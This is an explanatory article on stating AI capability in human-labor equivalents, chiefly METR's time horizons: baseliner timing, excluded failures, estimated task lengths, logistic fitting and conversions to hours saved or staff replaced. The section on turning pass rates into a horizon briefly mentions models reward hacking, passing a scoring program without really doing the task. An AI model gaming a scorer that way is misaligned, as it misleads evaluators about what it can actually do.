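# When measuring AI capability in human-labor equivalents misleads

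## What it means to state AI capability in human hours

A human-labor equivalent expresses what an AI system can do, or has done, in human working time or numbers of workers. Companies, researchers and journalists say, for example, that a model handles tasks that take a person eight hours, saves an office a certain number of hours a week, or does the work of a certain number of employees. The best-known such figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR has said, for instance, that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes.

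Human time is how long a person with the relevant skills takes to complete a task. An AI system's time horizon is the human time of tasks at which METR predicts the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of a little under five hours, which means it has about an even chance of completing a software task, of the kind METR tests, that takes a skilled person that long. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR gives a 95% confidence interval for this estimate of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the researcher who wrote the note admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

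Readers often take a time horizon to mean more than it does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the organisation's measurements, addresses common misreadings. According to METR, a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can act on its own. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that an AI can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours, or an eight-hour horizon mean that AI can automate all jobs. Headlines go further than these misreadings. For example, the title of Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) omits both the success rate and the kind of task.

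Even careful reporting can misdescribe METR's chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, warns that the chart measures neither how many jobs AI can displace nor the likelihood of an AI takeover. But it introduces the chart as an attempt to find out how long AI agents can work before getting stuck, which is different from how long the tasks take humans. It also describes the tasks as ones that agents complete "reliably", although METR's headline figure marks a 50% chance of success.

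### Five quantities in one unit

Much of the confusion arises because at least five different quantities are measured in hours. An invented example shows the differences. A firm wants a script that converts a supplier's price list into its own format, and it has an automatic test for the result. A freelancer who has never seen the firm's systems would need two hours. The firm's own engineer, who knows the format well, would need 50 minutes. The engineer gives the job to an AI agent, a model with tools for writing and running code. The agent runs for a total of 15 minutes, stopping after the first nine to ask whether the prices include tax. The engineer spends ten minutes writing the instructions and answering the question, 15 checking the script, and ten fixing a mistake that the test did not catch.

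| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Human time of the task | 2 hours, for a freelancer new to the project |
| Running time of the AI | 15 minutes |
| Longest stretch the AI works unattended | 9 minutes |
| Human time saved | 15 minutes, against the engineer's 50 |
| Human staff replaced | one eighth of a full-time post, at 20 such tasks a week |

A time horizon refers to the first row only. Running time is usually much shorter. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking up fewer things. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company hosting the model and the agent's setup.

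An agent's unattended time can be longer or shorter than the time a person would need for the same task. An agent that monitors a server overnight may run unattended for eight hours on a chore that would take a person a few minutes. The agent in the example has a two-hour task and needs help after nine minutes. METR's tasks cannot show how often this happens because none of them involves back-and-forth with a human, as the METR note points out.

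Hours saved are the human time a task would have taken without AI, minus the human time spent on it with AI, including instructing the AI and checking and repairing its work. The saving depends heavily on who would otherwise have done the task. If the firm had been about to hire the freelancer, the saving would be 85 minutes instead of 15. Gaps this large are realistic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code.

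If the script had turned out useless, the engineer would have lost the 25 minutes spent instructing and checking, and would then have done the job by hand. At a success rate of 50%, the engineer loses five minutes per attempt on average, even though the task is exactly as long as the agent's time horizon. According to the METR note, certain tasks, where reliability is critical and checking is hard, are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

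The largest claims come from the last row. If every attempt goes as well as the one described, giving the agent twenty such tasks a week saves the engineer five hours. Those tasks have a human time of 40 hours, which can be misread as the agent replacing one full-time worker. Whether the firm can manage with fewer staff depends on substitutability, the degree to which AI work can take the place of human work with no loss in the result. The firm may not be able to cut any staff if the five hours are scattered in quarter-hours through the week of an engineer who also negotiates with suppliers.

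Two further measures express these hours at the scale of organisations. A person-year is the work one person does in a year, and people use it to add up AI work as if it were staff. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, which makes a year about 2,000. The price-list script is therefore a thousandth of a person-year when measured by the freelancer's time, and less than half of that when measured by the engineer's.

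An acceleration factor is how many times faster a whole project or field advances with AI than it would without. Saving hours does not necessarily raise it. If the firm cannot open its new shop until a bank finishes an audit, five free hours a week do not bring the opening forward, and the acceleration factor is 1. Acceleration factors are hard to estimate for real organisations. The most prominent attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports its result: capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. That ratio compares two periods, and more computing power could also have raised the later rate, so getting an acceleration factor from it requires judging how much of the gain is due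 to AI. METR judged that AI probably accounts for most of it, but outsiders can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why people want the unit

Benchmark scores, the older way of reporting AI progress, have serious faults too. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. David Rein, a METR researcher, describes the problem in an interview with Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models do badly on a new benchmark at first, developers improve them, and eventually the benchmark saturates, meaning that scores reach a ceiling and are no longer informative. Since each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, anyone comparing the models of 2017 with those of 2025 had to use different benchmarks and guess how much harder the newer one was. An employer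 or a legislator also can't tell from a score of 70% what a model could do on a working day.

Kwa and colleagues add that benchmark tasks are often artificial, and that test designers often pick tasks because current models fail them, which biases comparisons with people. Their solution, published by METR in March 2025, was to label each task with the time it takes a person. The tasks range from picking out the shell script among four file names (three seconds), to working out the rules for a data conversion from examples (56 minutes), to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours). This puts OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, at two seconds, and o3 from 2025, at 110 minutes, on the same scale. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing the idea earlier and note similar concepts in Carlsmith and Cotra.

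Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, still defends measuring AI capability in human time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive, but does not take the specific number for the newest model literally.

Rein chose to measure tasks by length rather than difficulty to factor out expertise and get closer to the number of actions a task requires. Difficulty is usually judged by how few people can solve a problem, and by that standard models had already reached the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad while still struggling with chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. Filan objected that measuring length hides real differences between skills. People who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand need a couple of minutes to do it, and people who can solve a simple differential equation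 may need about as long, though the second skill is much rarer. Rein agreed that this was a good point and said the area was still open. When hours are converted into money or headcount, it is easy to overlook that this scale counts an hour of specialist work the same as an hour of routine work, although employers pay different amounts for them.

Measuring capability in hours doesn't prevent saturation either. Hours have no upper limit, but someone has to build and time the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR's page marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that set. In November 2026 METR released an update with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update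 is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and the rest of its title adds that measurement is becoming more difficult.

### What counts as one task

METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Without this restriction, anyone could make a long task by combining short ones. Under this definition, 1,000 separate one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching a ten-million-word text for one passage is likewise a short task repeated. Many people, or many copies of a model, could split up either job without needing to know what the others had found. METR contrasts these jobs with debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

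A time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, in terms of the time it would take a person, while person-years measure the total amount of work. A model that manages one-hour tasks can complete 2,000 of them, which add up to a person-year of work, but it may still be unable to carry out a single project that would take one person a year. Conversely, a modest time horizon doesn't limit the total work a model can do, provided the work divides well into short tasks.

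The definition becomes less clear for very long tasks, because most projects that take people months involve colleagues, while METR's tasks are self-contained. According to the METR note, a three-year time horizon could mean completing a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or doing the whole job with no one else involved. The note concludes that there is no right answer, because nothing in the tasks shows which is meant.

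### The chain of conversions

Going from the time a person takes on a task to a claim about the labor market requires a series of conversions, and their errors multiply. If three conversions each overstate by 50%, the final figure is more than three times the true value.

To build the series, METR first pays baseliners, skilled people who do the test tasks so that their time can be measured. The measured times depend on who the baseliners are and what they already know about a project. METR advises reading its two-hour tasks as two hours for a low-context worker, such as a freelancer or a new hire. Passes and failures by an AI system are then converted into a time horizon using a success curve, the estimated probability that the system completes a task as a function of how long the task takes people. This works only to the extent that human time predicts difficulty for AI, and the relation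 is uneven. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.

The steps so far all concern test tasks, mostly scored automatically. Converting those results into work that people accept is a further step, and it probably lowers the figure in hours considerably. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks delegated to them that take people two to four hours. In the same month Faisal, relaying The Information, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week on METR's tasks. If the work week is METR's usual 50% figure, the two estimates differ by a factor of ten or more at nearly the same success rate. Different models may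 explain some of the gap, but the difference in tasks is another obvious possible cause. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an even wider gap, with horizons at 80% success 33 times as long on METR's scale as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR side from a general index of benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are less reliable than their direction.

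Accepted work has to be converted into hours saved, and people are poor judges of their own savings. The Star recounts a METR trial in which software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. A follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speedup of about 20%. Hours saved cannot be calculated from a time horizon alone. The METR note says that the conversion requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand when they work with a given model on tasks of a given length.

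People then convert hours saved, or sometimes just hours of human time, into workers or person-years, which they use to estimate growth and employment and to judge danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling risky capabilities, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting it requires that overall progress in capabilities run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the cause plausibly be AI doing the research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In a securities filing the same week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" it.

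## Timing the human who sets the scale

METR's time horizons depend on measurements or estimates of how long tasks take humans. For the original set of about 170 tasks, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by baseliners, totaling 2,529 hours. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

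### How METR times a task

A baseliner works in the same computing environment as an AI agent, generally with the same instructions and tools, and tries to finish as quickly as possible. METR records screen and sound to prevent cheating, and excludes attempts that used forbidden AI tools. Baseliners earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. A program scores the result. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and METR averages the times of the successful ones.

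Two groups of tasks depart from this procedure. The shortest tasks take a few seconds and would be impossible to time in the usual environment, where starting and submitting can add tens of seconds. METR's staff did these on a special web page, where the clock starts after the general instructions and stops when the person picks an answer. For a handful of hard research-engineering tasks, METR fixed the time instead of measuring it. Baseliners got eight hours to score as high as they could, and the average score of those who used seven to nine hours became the mark an AI has to reach. These baseliners were allowed AI tools, so the mark may be too high.

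Even in the standard procedure, people spend part of the recorded time on things other than the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a "ten-minute task" may contain as little as two and a half minutes of work on the problem.

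METR averages working times with the geometric mean, which for three times is the cube root of their product. Working times tend to differ by ratios, with one person needing half the typical time, another double, and a few far longer. The logarithms of such times roughly follow a bell curve, so the geometric mean estimates the median, the time of a typical successful attempt. One very slow person moves it much less than they would move an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better.

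People vary widely in how long they take to do the same task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. On the same assumptions, the average of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6, and the average of two within a factor of two. So if two people complete a task in an average of two hours, its true length could easily be one hour or four.

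### Whose time counts

Hiring faster or slower baseliners would change every AI system's time horizon. In METR's success curve, an AI's chance of completing a task depends on the ratio between its horizon and the task's human time. If all the baseliners worked twice as fast, every human time would halve and so would every horizon, even though the systems' capabilities had not changed.

Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens both the human times and the models' horizons. According to METR's January 2026 note, top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. The same model therefore has a longer horizon when measured against an ordinary programmer than when measured against the people who built it.

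Familiarity with the project can matter even more than skill. Kwa and colleagues tested this with real, recent issues (faults to fix or changes to make) from one of METR's own code repositories. They noted how long the repository's maintainers had needed, then had outside contractors from the baseliner pool try the same issues. Maintainers marked the solutions as they would a colleague's work. A 1 meant the code could be accepted as it stood, 0.75 that it could be accepted despite small blemishes, and 0.25 that it needed changes first.

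| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Reweighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.6 | 0.25 |
| One half of an issue that combined two jobs | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Comments in ten program files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

The lowest ratio is probably too low, because after 113 minutes the contractor still had not produced usable code. There are only four comparisons, all from one repository, and one used a slightly different version of the issue. They show that the gap can be very large, but they don't establish how large it is in a typical firm.

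GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 also tried the issues. Writing comments in ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and the models failed in about 30 runs. These models could complete many five-minute tasks in METR's set, so their failure is surprising if the maintainer's time is used. It is expected from their time horizons if the contractor's time is used. Across the issues, contractor times fitted the models' results reasonably well and maintainer times did not. This is the main evidence for METR's advice to read its hours as the time a low-context worker would need.

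Contractors, though, often did not know the tools and methods that the code relied on, whereas the models knew these but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. The match between contractor times and the models' results in early 2025 may therefore be partly a coincidence, and newer models that handle large codebases better could break it.

METR designed its test tasks to need little context, which should make the gap smaller there than in its repository. It still warns on its methods page that the human times probably overestimate what an expert would need, because professionals know far more about their daily work than a baseliner knows about a test task. METR's hours are roughly right for an employer who would otherwise give the work to a newcomer, but one who would give it to an experienced insider should expect a shorter horizon. If the ratios in the table applied, a two-hour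 horizon would correspond to 6 to 21 minutes of the insider's time.

### Failed attempts and averages

In the original study, only 286 of the 558 attempts on tasks longer than about a minute succeeded. METR leaves the failures out of the human times, partly because baselining is expensive and working out how the chance of success rises with time spent would take many more attempts per task. Many people also failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI. Some lacked the expertise, and some seem to have been bored or interrupted. The payment scheme added to the failures, because a stuck contractor could often earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task.

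Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because it removes people who would have needed a long time. It also selects for skill, since the remaining times come only from people who can do the task, and on a hard task they may be a minority of the profession. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. If those tasks are longer than their labels, METR is underestimating the AI systems that complete them.

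An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Four engineers each try to merge two customer databases. Three succeed, after one, two and four hours. The fourth gives up after three hours.

| Rule | Human time |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's rule) | 2 h |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 2 h 20 min |
| Geometric mean of all four, as if the fourth had finished at three hours | 2 h 13 min |
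| Survival analysis: the fourth would have needed more than three hours | 2 h 33 min |
| All hours worked, divided by the number of successes | 3 h 20 min |
| Fastest success | 1 h |
| Slowest success | 4 h |

Treating the fourth engineer as if they had finished is a mistake. If they had quit after ten minutes instead of three hours, the same rule would have cut the human time to just over an hour, and a failure would have made the task look easier. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, avoids this mistake. It estimates the typical time that makes all four observations most likely, given that the fourth engineer's time is unknown but longer than three hours. The figure in the table is based on the assumption that engineers differ as much as METR's baseliners do.

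Whether to count the failure depends on its cause. If the fourth engineer left to collect a sick child, we still know that the job takes that person longer than three hours, and survival analysis handles this correctly. If they were bored from the start and barely tried, the attempt shows very little and is better dropped. If the databases contained a trap that would also catch many AI agents, dropping the attempt hides part of what makes the task hard. METR's failures are difficult to sort this way because it was often unclear why people stopped.

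The arithmetic mean is about 25% higher than the geometric mean across METR's data, according to the METR note. The geometric mean better describes a typical attempt, but a manager budgeting for a hundred database merges needs the arithmetic mean, because slow attempts add more hours than fast ones save. If the firm also pays for failed attempts, each finished merge takes 3 hours 20 minutes of paid staff time. Multiplying METR's human times by a number of tasks will therefore tend to underestimate the total staff hours, even if every time is accurate.

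METR also counts an AI's failures against its horizon but leaves out the failures of its human baseliners. When Kwa and colleagues applied the AI procedure to the baseliners, they got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. They think the payment scheme made this figure artificially low.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human success rates anyway. METR requires the same success rate from AI systems at every task length, while people succeed less often as tasks get longer. A 50% requirement on long tasks may therefore be higher than the rate the baseliners achieved. AI systems reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027 when measured against the baseliners' own rates. The objection to a fixed rate is good, but the baseliners' rates depend heavily on how METR paid them. If a different contract had persuaded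 more baseliners to keep going, the date would be later. Settling the question would require new baselines in which people have good reason to persist on long tasks.

### Times that nobody measured

Some tasks have no usable measured time because nobody tried them under timed conditions or too few people succeeded. The original study relied on researchers' estimates for 21 of its 169 tasks (12%). Nguyen and Fithian report that the expanded set of 228 tasks uses expert estimates instead of measured times for 29% of them. The estimates draw on the judgment of researchers and specialists, how long similar tasks took, and trial runs by METR staff to check that a task worked.

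METR tested such estimates on tasks that people had also completed under timed conditions. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt, so an expert's guess is only somewhat less accurate than timing one person. The test could not include tasks that everyone failed or that were too long to time, and estimates may be worse for those.

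The gaps are mostly in the longer tasks, where they matter most for current models. According to the METR note, most of these tasks have no baselines. Newsroom America reports that the tasks added in November 2026 also have estimated times.

Errors in the time estimates do more harm when they depend on task length than when they are random, because many random errors cancel. Kwa and colleagues found a clear case in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults from large open-source projects. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Four faults labelled as taking less than 15 minutes took baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, while the midpoint used for that label was about four minutes. Two faults labelled as taking one to four hours took between two and three hours, which matches the label. The labels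 were therefore about eight times too short for easy faults and about right for harder ones.

Labels like these shorten the horizons of weak models, which complete mainly easy tasks, but barely change those of strong models, so progress looks too fast. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while the stronger o1 had a slightly longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks over a similar period. Kwa and colleagues checked only six faults, so they offer the bad labels only as a possible explanation for the difference.

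Random errors in the human times also inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Some of the longest labels are too long by chance, so the tasks with those labels are, on average, probably shorter than they appear. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR puts little weight on the exact number and can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A cruder check, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

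Dropping failed attempts makes long tasks look too short, while random errors make them look too long. Nobody has established which effect is larger, and correcting for only one would be a mistake.

### Levels and trends

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) reran METR's calculation without treating the human times as exactly known. Accounting for this uncertainty widens the confidence intervals by 14%, and counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between baseliners would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation.

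The 14% is small because the mistakes on individual tasks are partly independent, so many of them cancel across 228 tasks. The factor of 2.3 applies to a mistake that all tasks share. Suppose METR's baseliners as a group are faster than the workers a reader has in mind, by the typical gap between two baseliners. A reported horizon of 12 hours could then be 28 hours for those workers, or about 5 hours if the baseliners were slower by the same factor. More tasks or more attempts by the same kind of people would not reveal this error. METR's intervals do not cover it either, because they come from resampling tasks and attempts.

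Doubling times are much more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error shared by all horizons cancels out. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, a model that really went from one hour to two appears to go from 2.3 hours to 4.6, which is still one doubling. A shared error also affects forecasts less than an error in the doubling time does. Kwa and colleagues calculated when AI would reach a one-month horizon, starting from o1's 39 minutes. The date would be 0.6 years later if all horizons were half as long as measured, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

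ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which could bias the doubling time. The public data aren't enough to test this, so ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data needed. Suppose an ordinary baseliner would need one hour for a short task and eight for a long one, but a stronger baseliner did the long task in four. AI systems that progressed from the first task to the second would have made three doublings, but METR would count two. The measured doubling time would be 50% too long, and AI would be improving faster than the chart indicates.

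Such an error has a limited effect on the trend over the chart's whole history. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or some 13 doublings, so a fourfold error at the top would add or remove only two doublings. The effect is larger over short periods. According to the METR note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. If the labels on the long tasks were off by a factor of two, the real growth could have been threefold or twelvefold. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, raised this problem about the apparent acceleration of 2025, which depends largely on long tasks that nobody timed.

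### Problems that no person has solved

All of these methods assume that somebody can do the task. Kwa and colleagues used only tasks that at least one person had already completed. In 2026, however, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve, so no human completion time exists for those problems.

One of these problems concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and is used in phones and medical scanners. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that needs roughly n log n steps for n data points. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes algorithms that OpenAI's AI generated in October, which need very slightly fewer steps, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), OpenAI proved seven weeks later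 that in the standard model of such calculations, the Fourier transform needs only about n times the square root of log n steps, and that no method can do better. The other problem is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open question in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved it in December by constructing shapes that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly.

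Computers have checked the proofs of the November result and of the main topological result, so those results are not in doubt. But there is no human time to record for them. It is as if all four engineers in the database example had given up. There would be no successful times from which to take a geometric mean. Survival analysis would not give a time either, because the longer the assumed time, the better it would fit the four failures. The failures would show only that the job takes longer than anyone spent on it.

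One possible substitute is the number of years a problem stood open. The Fourier problem stood open for 61 years, counting from Cooley and Tukey, or about 120,000 working hours at 2,000 hours a year. That figure would be right only if exactly one person had worked on it full-time throughout. It also gives nearly the same value to the October result, which barely improved on the old method, and the November result, which settled the question. For the topological problem, even the starting date is debatable. Michael Freedman settled the continuous version in 1982, but the smooth question is older.

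Adding up the years researchers spent on a problem would come closer to measuring the work. But nobody keeps such records, and it is unclear what belongs in the total. Much of the work on a famous problem goes into theories that have other uses, and the AI may have built on them. Several people may also have spent years on the same dead end. The total mostly reflects how attractive the problem was. David Harvey, in an October 2026 note on the multiplication algorithm, says that people widely believed n log n to be the best possible. Few researchers spend their careers looking for something they believe doesn't exist, so a count of researcher-years could make a surprising discovery look as if it took little work.

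The remaining option is to ask experts how long a person would have needed. METR's experts are often wrong by a factor of two or more on ordinary programming tasks, even though they can compare those with tasks people have completed. For an open problem, they have no such comparison, and their answer depends on when they are asked. Before October, a specialist who believed n log n was the limit for multiplication would have said no amount of time was enough. After reading the solution, the same specialist might estimate a few months, because the hard part was having the idea. Neither answer is the time a person without the solution would need.

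Even a correct human time would not give a time horizon, which also requires a success rate. To say that an AI system has a 50% horizon of 100,000 hours, someone would have to give it many problems that would take humans about that long and count how many it solved. Companies announce the problems their systems solve but rarely list all the failures. For open mathematical problems, a low success rate may be acceptable because one checked proof is valuable even after a hundred failures, but a 50% horizon does not reflect that value.

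A report that gives only a system's ordinary time horizon can seriously understate what the system can do. METR's earlier tasks give no reliable measurement above 16 hours, so a system that settled a decades-old question could appear on METR's page as "more than 16 hours". Extending the scale upward wouldn't fully solve this. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite time horizon. An AI that could also solve problems beyond any human expert would have the same infinite horizon, so the two would be indistinguishable on the scale.

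It is sometimes possible to estimate how long people would take to do work that nobody has done. If a company wants ten million lines of old code translated into a new programming language, it can get a usable estimate by timing engineers on a random sample of the files and adding an allowance for fitting the pieces together. This works because people know how to do each part, and only the volume has deterred them. When the obstacle is an idea that nobody has had, it is better to leave out the figure in hours and report which problem the system solved, who had tried it before, how the proof was checked, and how many similar problems the system failed to solve.

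## Turning pass rates into a time horizon

Once each task has a human completion time, METR has an AI system attempt all of them. METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results, and adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the model six independent times on each test task, limiting the time and the amount of text the model can process. A scoring program marks each run as a pass or a failure. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, in which the model passed without really doing the task, and correct those scores.

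This produces a thousand or more passes and failures on tasks that take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR fits a success curve to these results to get a single number.

### The curve and its two parameters

METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes. Its formula is simplest in terms of log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which makes them 0 and 1.39 in these two cases. The formula is:

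log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(human time)

If human time is in minutes, a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time human time doubles. METR chooses the values of a and b that make the AI's actual passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

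Suppose an invented AI has a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is the human time t at which the log-odds are 0:

0 = 4.2 − 0.6 · log₂(t), so log₂(t) = 7 and t = 2⁷ = 128 minutes

Its 80% horizon is the human time at which the log-odds are 1.39:

1.39 = 4.2 − 0.6 · log₂(t), so log₂(t) is about 4.7 and t is about 26 minutes

The same two numbers give a horizon for any other success rate.

| Success rate | Log-odds | Horizon of the invented AI |
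|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 10 h 35 min |
| 50% | 0 | 2 h 8 min |
| 80% | 1.39 | 26 min |
| 90% | 2.20 | 10 min |
| 99% | 4.60 | 38 s |

Raising a from 4.2 to 4.8 would double every horizon in the table. The ratio between any two horizons depends only on b. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon at b = 0.6, and would be a little under half of it at b = 1.2.

The invented values are close to those of a real model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which relays METR's results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies that a is about 4.0 and b about 0.57. The same post shows that the ranking of models can depend on the success rate. xAI's Grok 4 had a longer horizon than o3 at 50% (1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes), but o3 had the longer one at 80%.

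Because one curve has to fit tasks of all lengths, a model that becomes more reliable on very short tasks can look less capable on METR's headline measure, the 50% horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. Changing all its failures on short tasks to passes in the data lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to around 9. Those failures had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without them the curve is steeper, which lengthens the 80% horizon but shortens the 50% one.

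Each AI may not need its own b. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's usual method with a version that gives all AIs the same b, which METR had also tried. The shared-b version predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better on 11 of 12 measures. If b really is the same for all AIs, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so quoting both gives no more information than quoting one.

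### Why there is no 99% horizon

An employer who needs near-perfect results would want the 99% horizon, but METR does not publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks. An AI that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so even passing all 300 would only just support a claim of 99% reliability. METR's set has 228 tasks, spread over all lengths. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. It also says that broken tasks would have a large effect. A perfect AI would score 99% if the scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers on one task in a hundred.

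Anyone can still calculate a 99% horizon from a and b, as in the table, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. An S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution, with the same 50% and 80% horizons as the invented AI, gives a 99% horizon of 92 seconds instead of 38. It is hard to tell the two shapes apart from results in the middle of the range. Chess ratings had the same problem. Lewis explains that chess switched from the normal curve to the logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks have too few results at the extremes to choose between the curves this way.

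METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. This is plausible, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks because both horizons come from the same fitted curve.

### What an even chance hides

A 50% success rate could mean that an AI has an even chance on every task of a given length, or that it always completes half of those tasks and never completes the rest. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

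If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs on a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. For GPT-5 this happened on about two thirds of the tasks. The difference matters to anyone who plans to rerun an AI when it fails. With coin tosses, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 50% to 75%, and a third to 88%. But if GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50% chance on each run of the rest, a second attempt raises the success rate to only 58%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%.

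Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the AIs and tasks. If runs were independent and the fitted curves correct, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would all pass or all fail, mostly because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI. The actual share is 83%. Some tasks are easier or harder for AI than you'd expect from how long they take humans, and some suit a particular AI unusually well or badly. So a firm can't learn much about a specific job from a model's time horizon, but a few trial runs on that job will usually show whether the model can do it.

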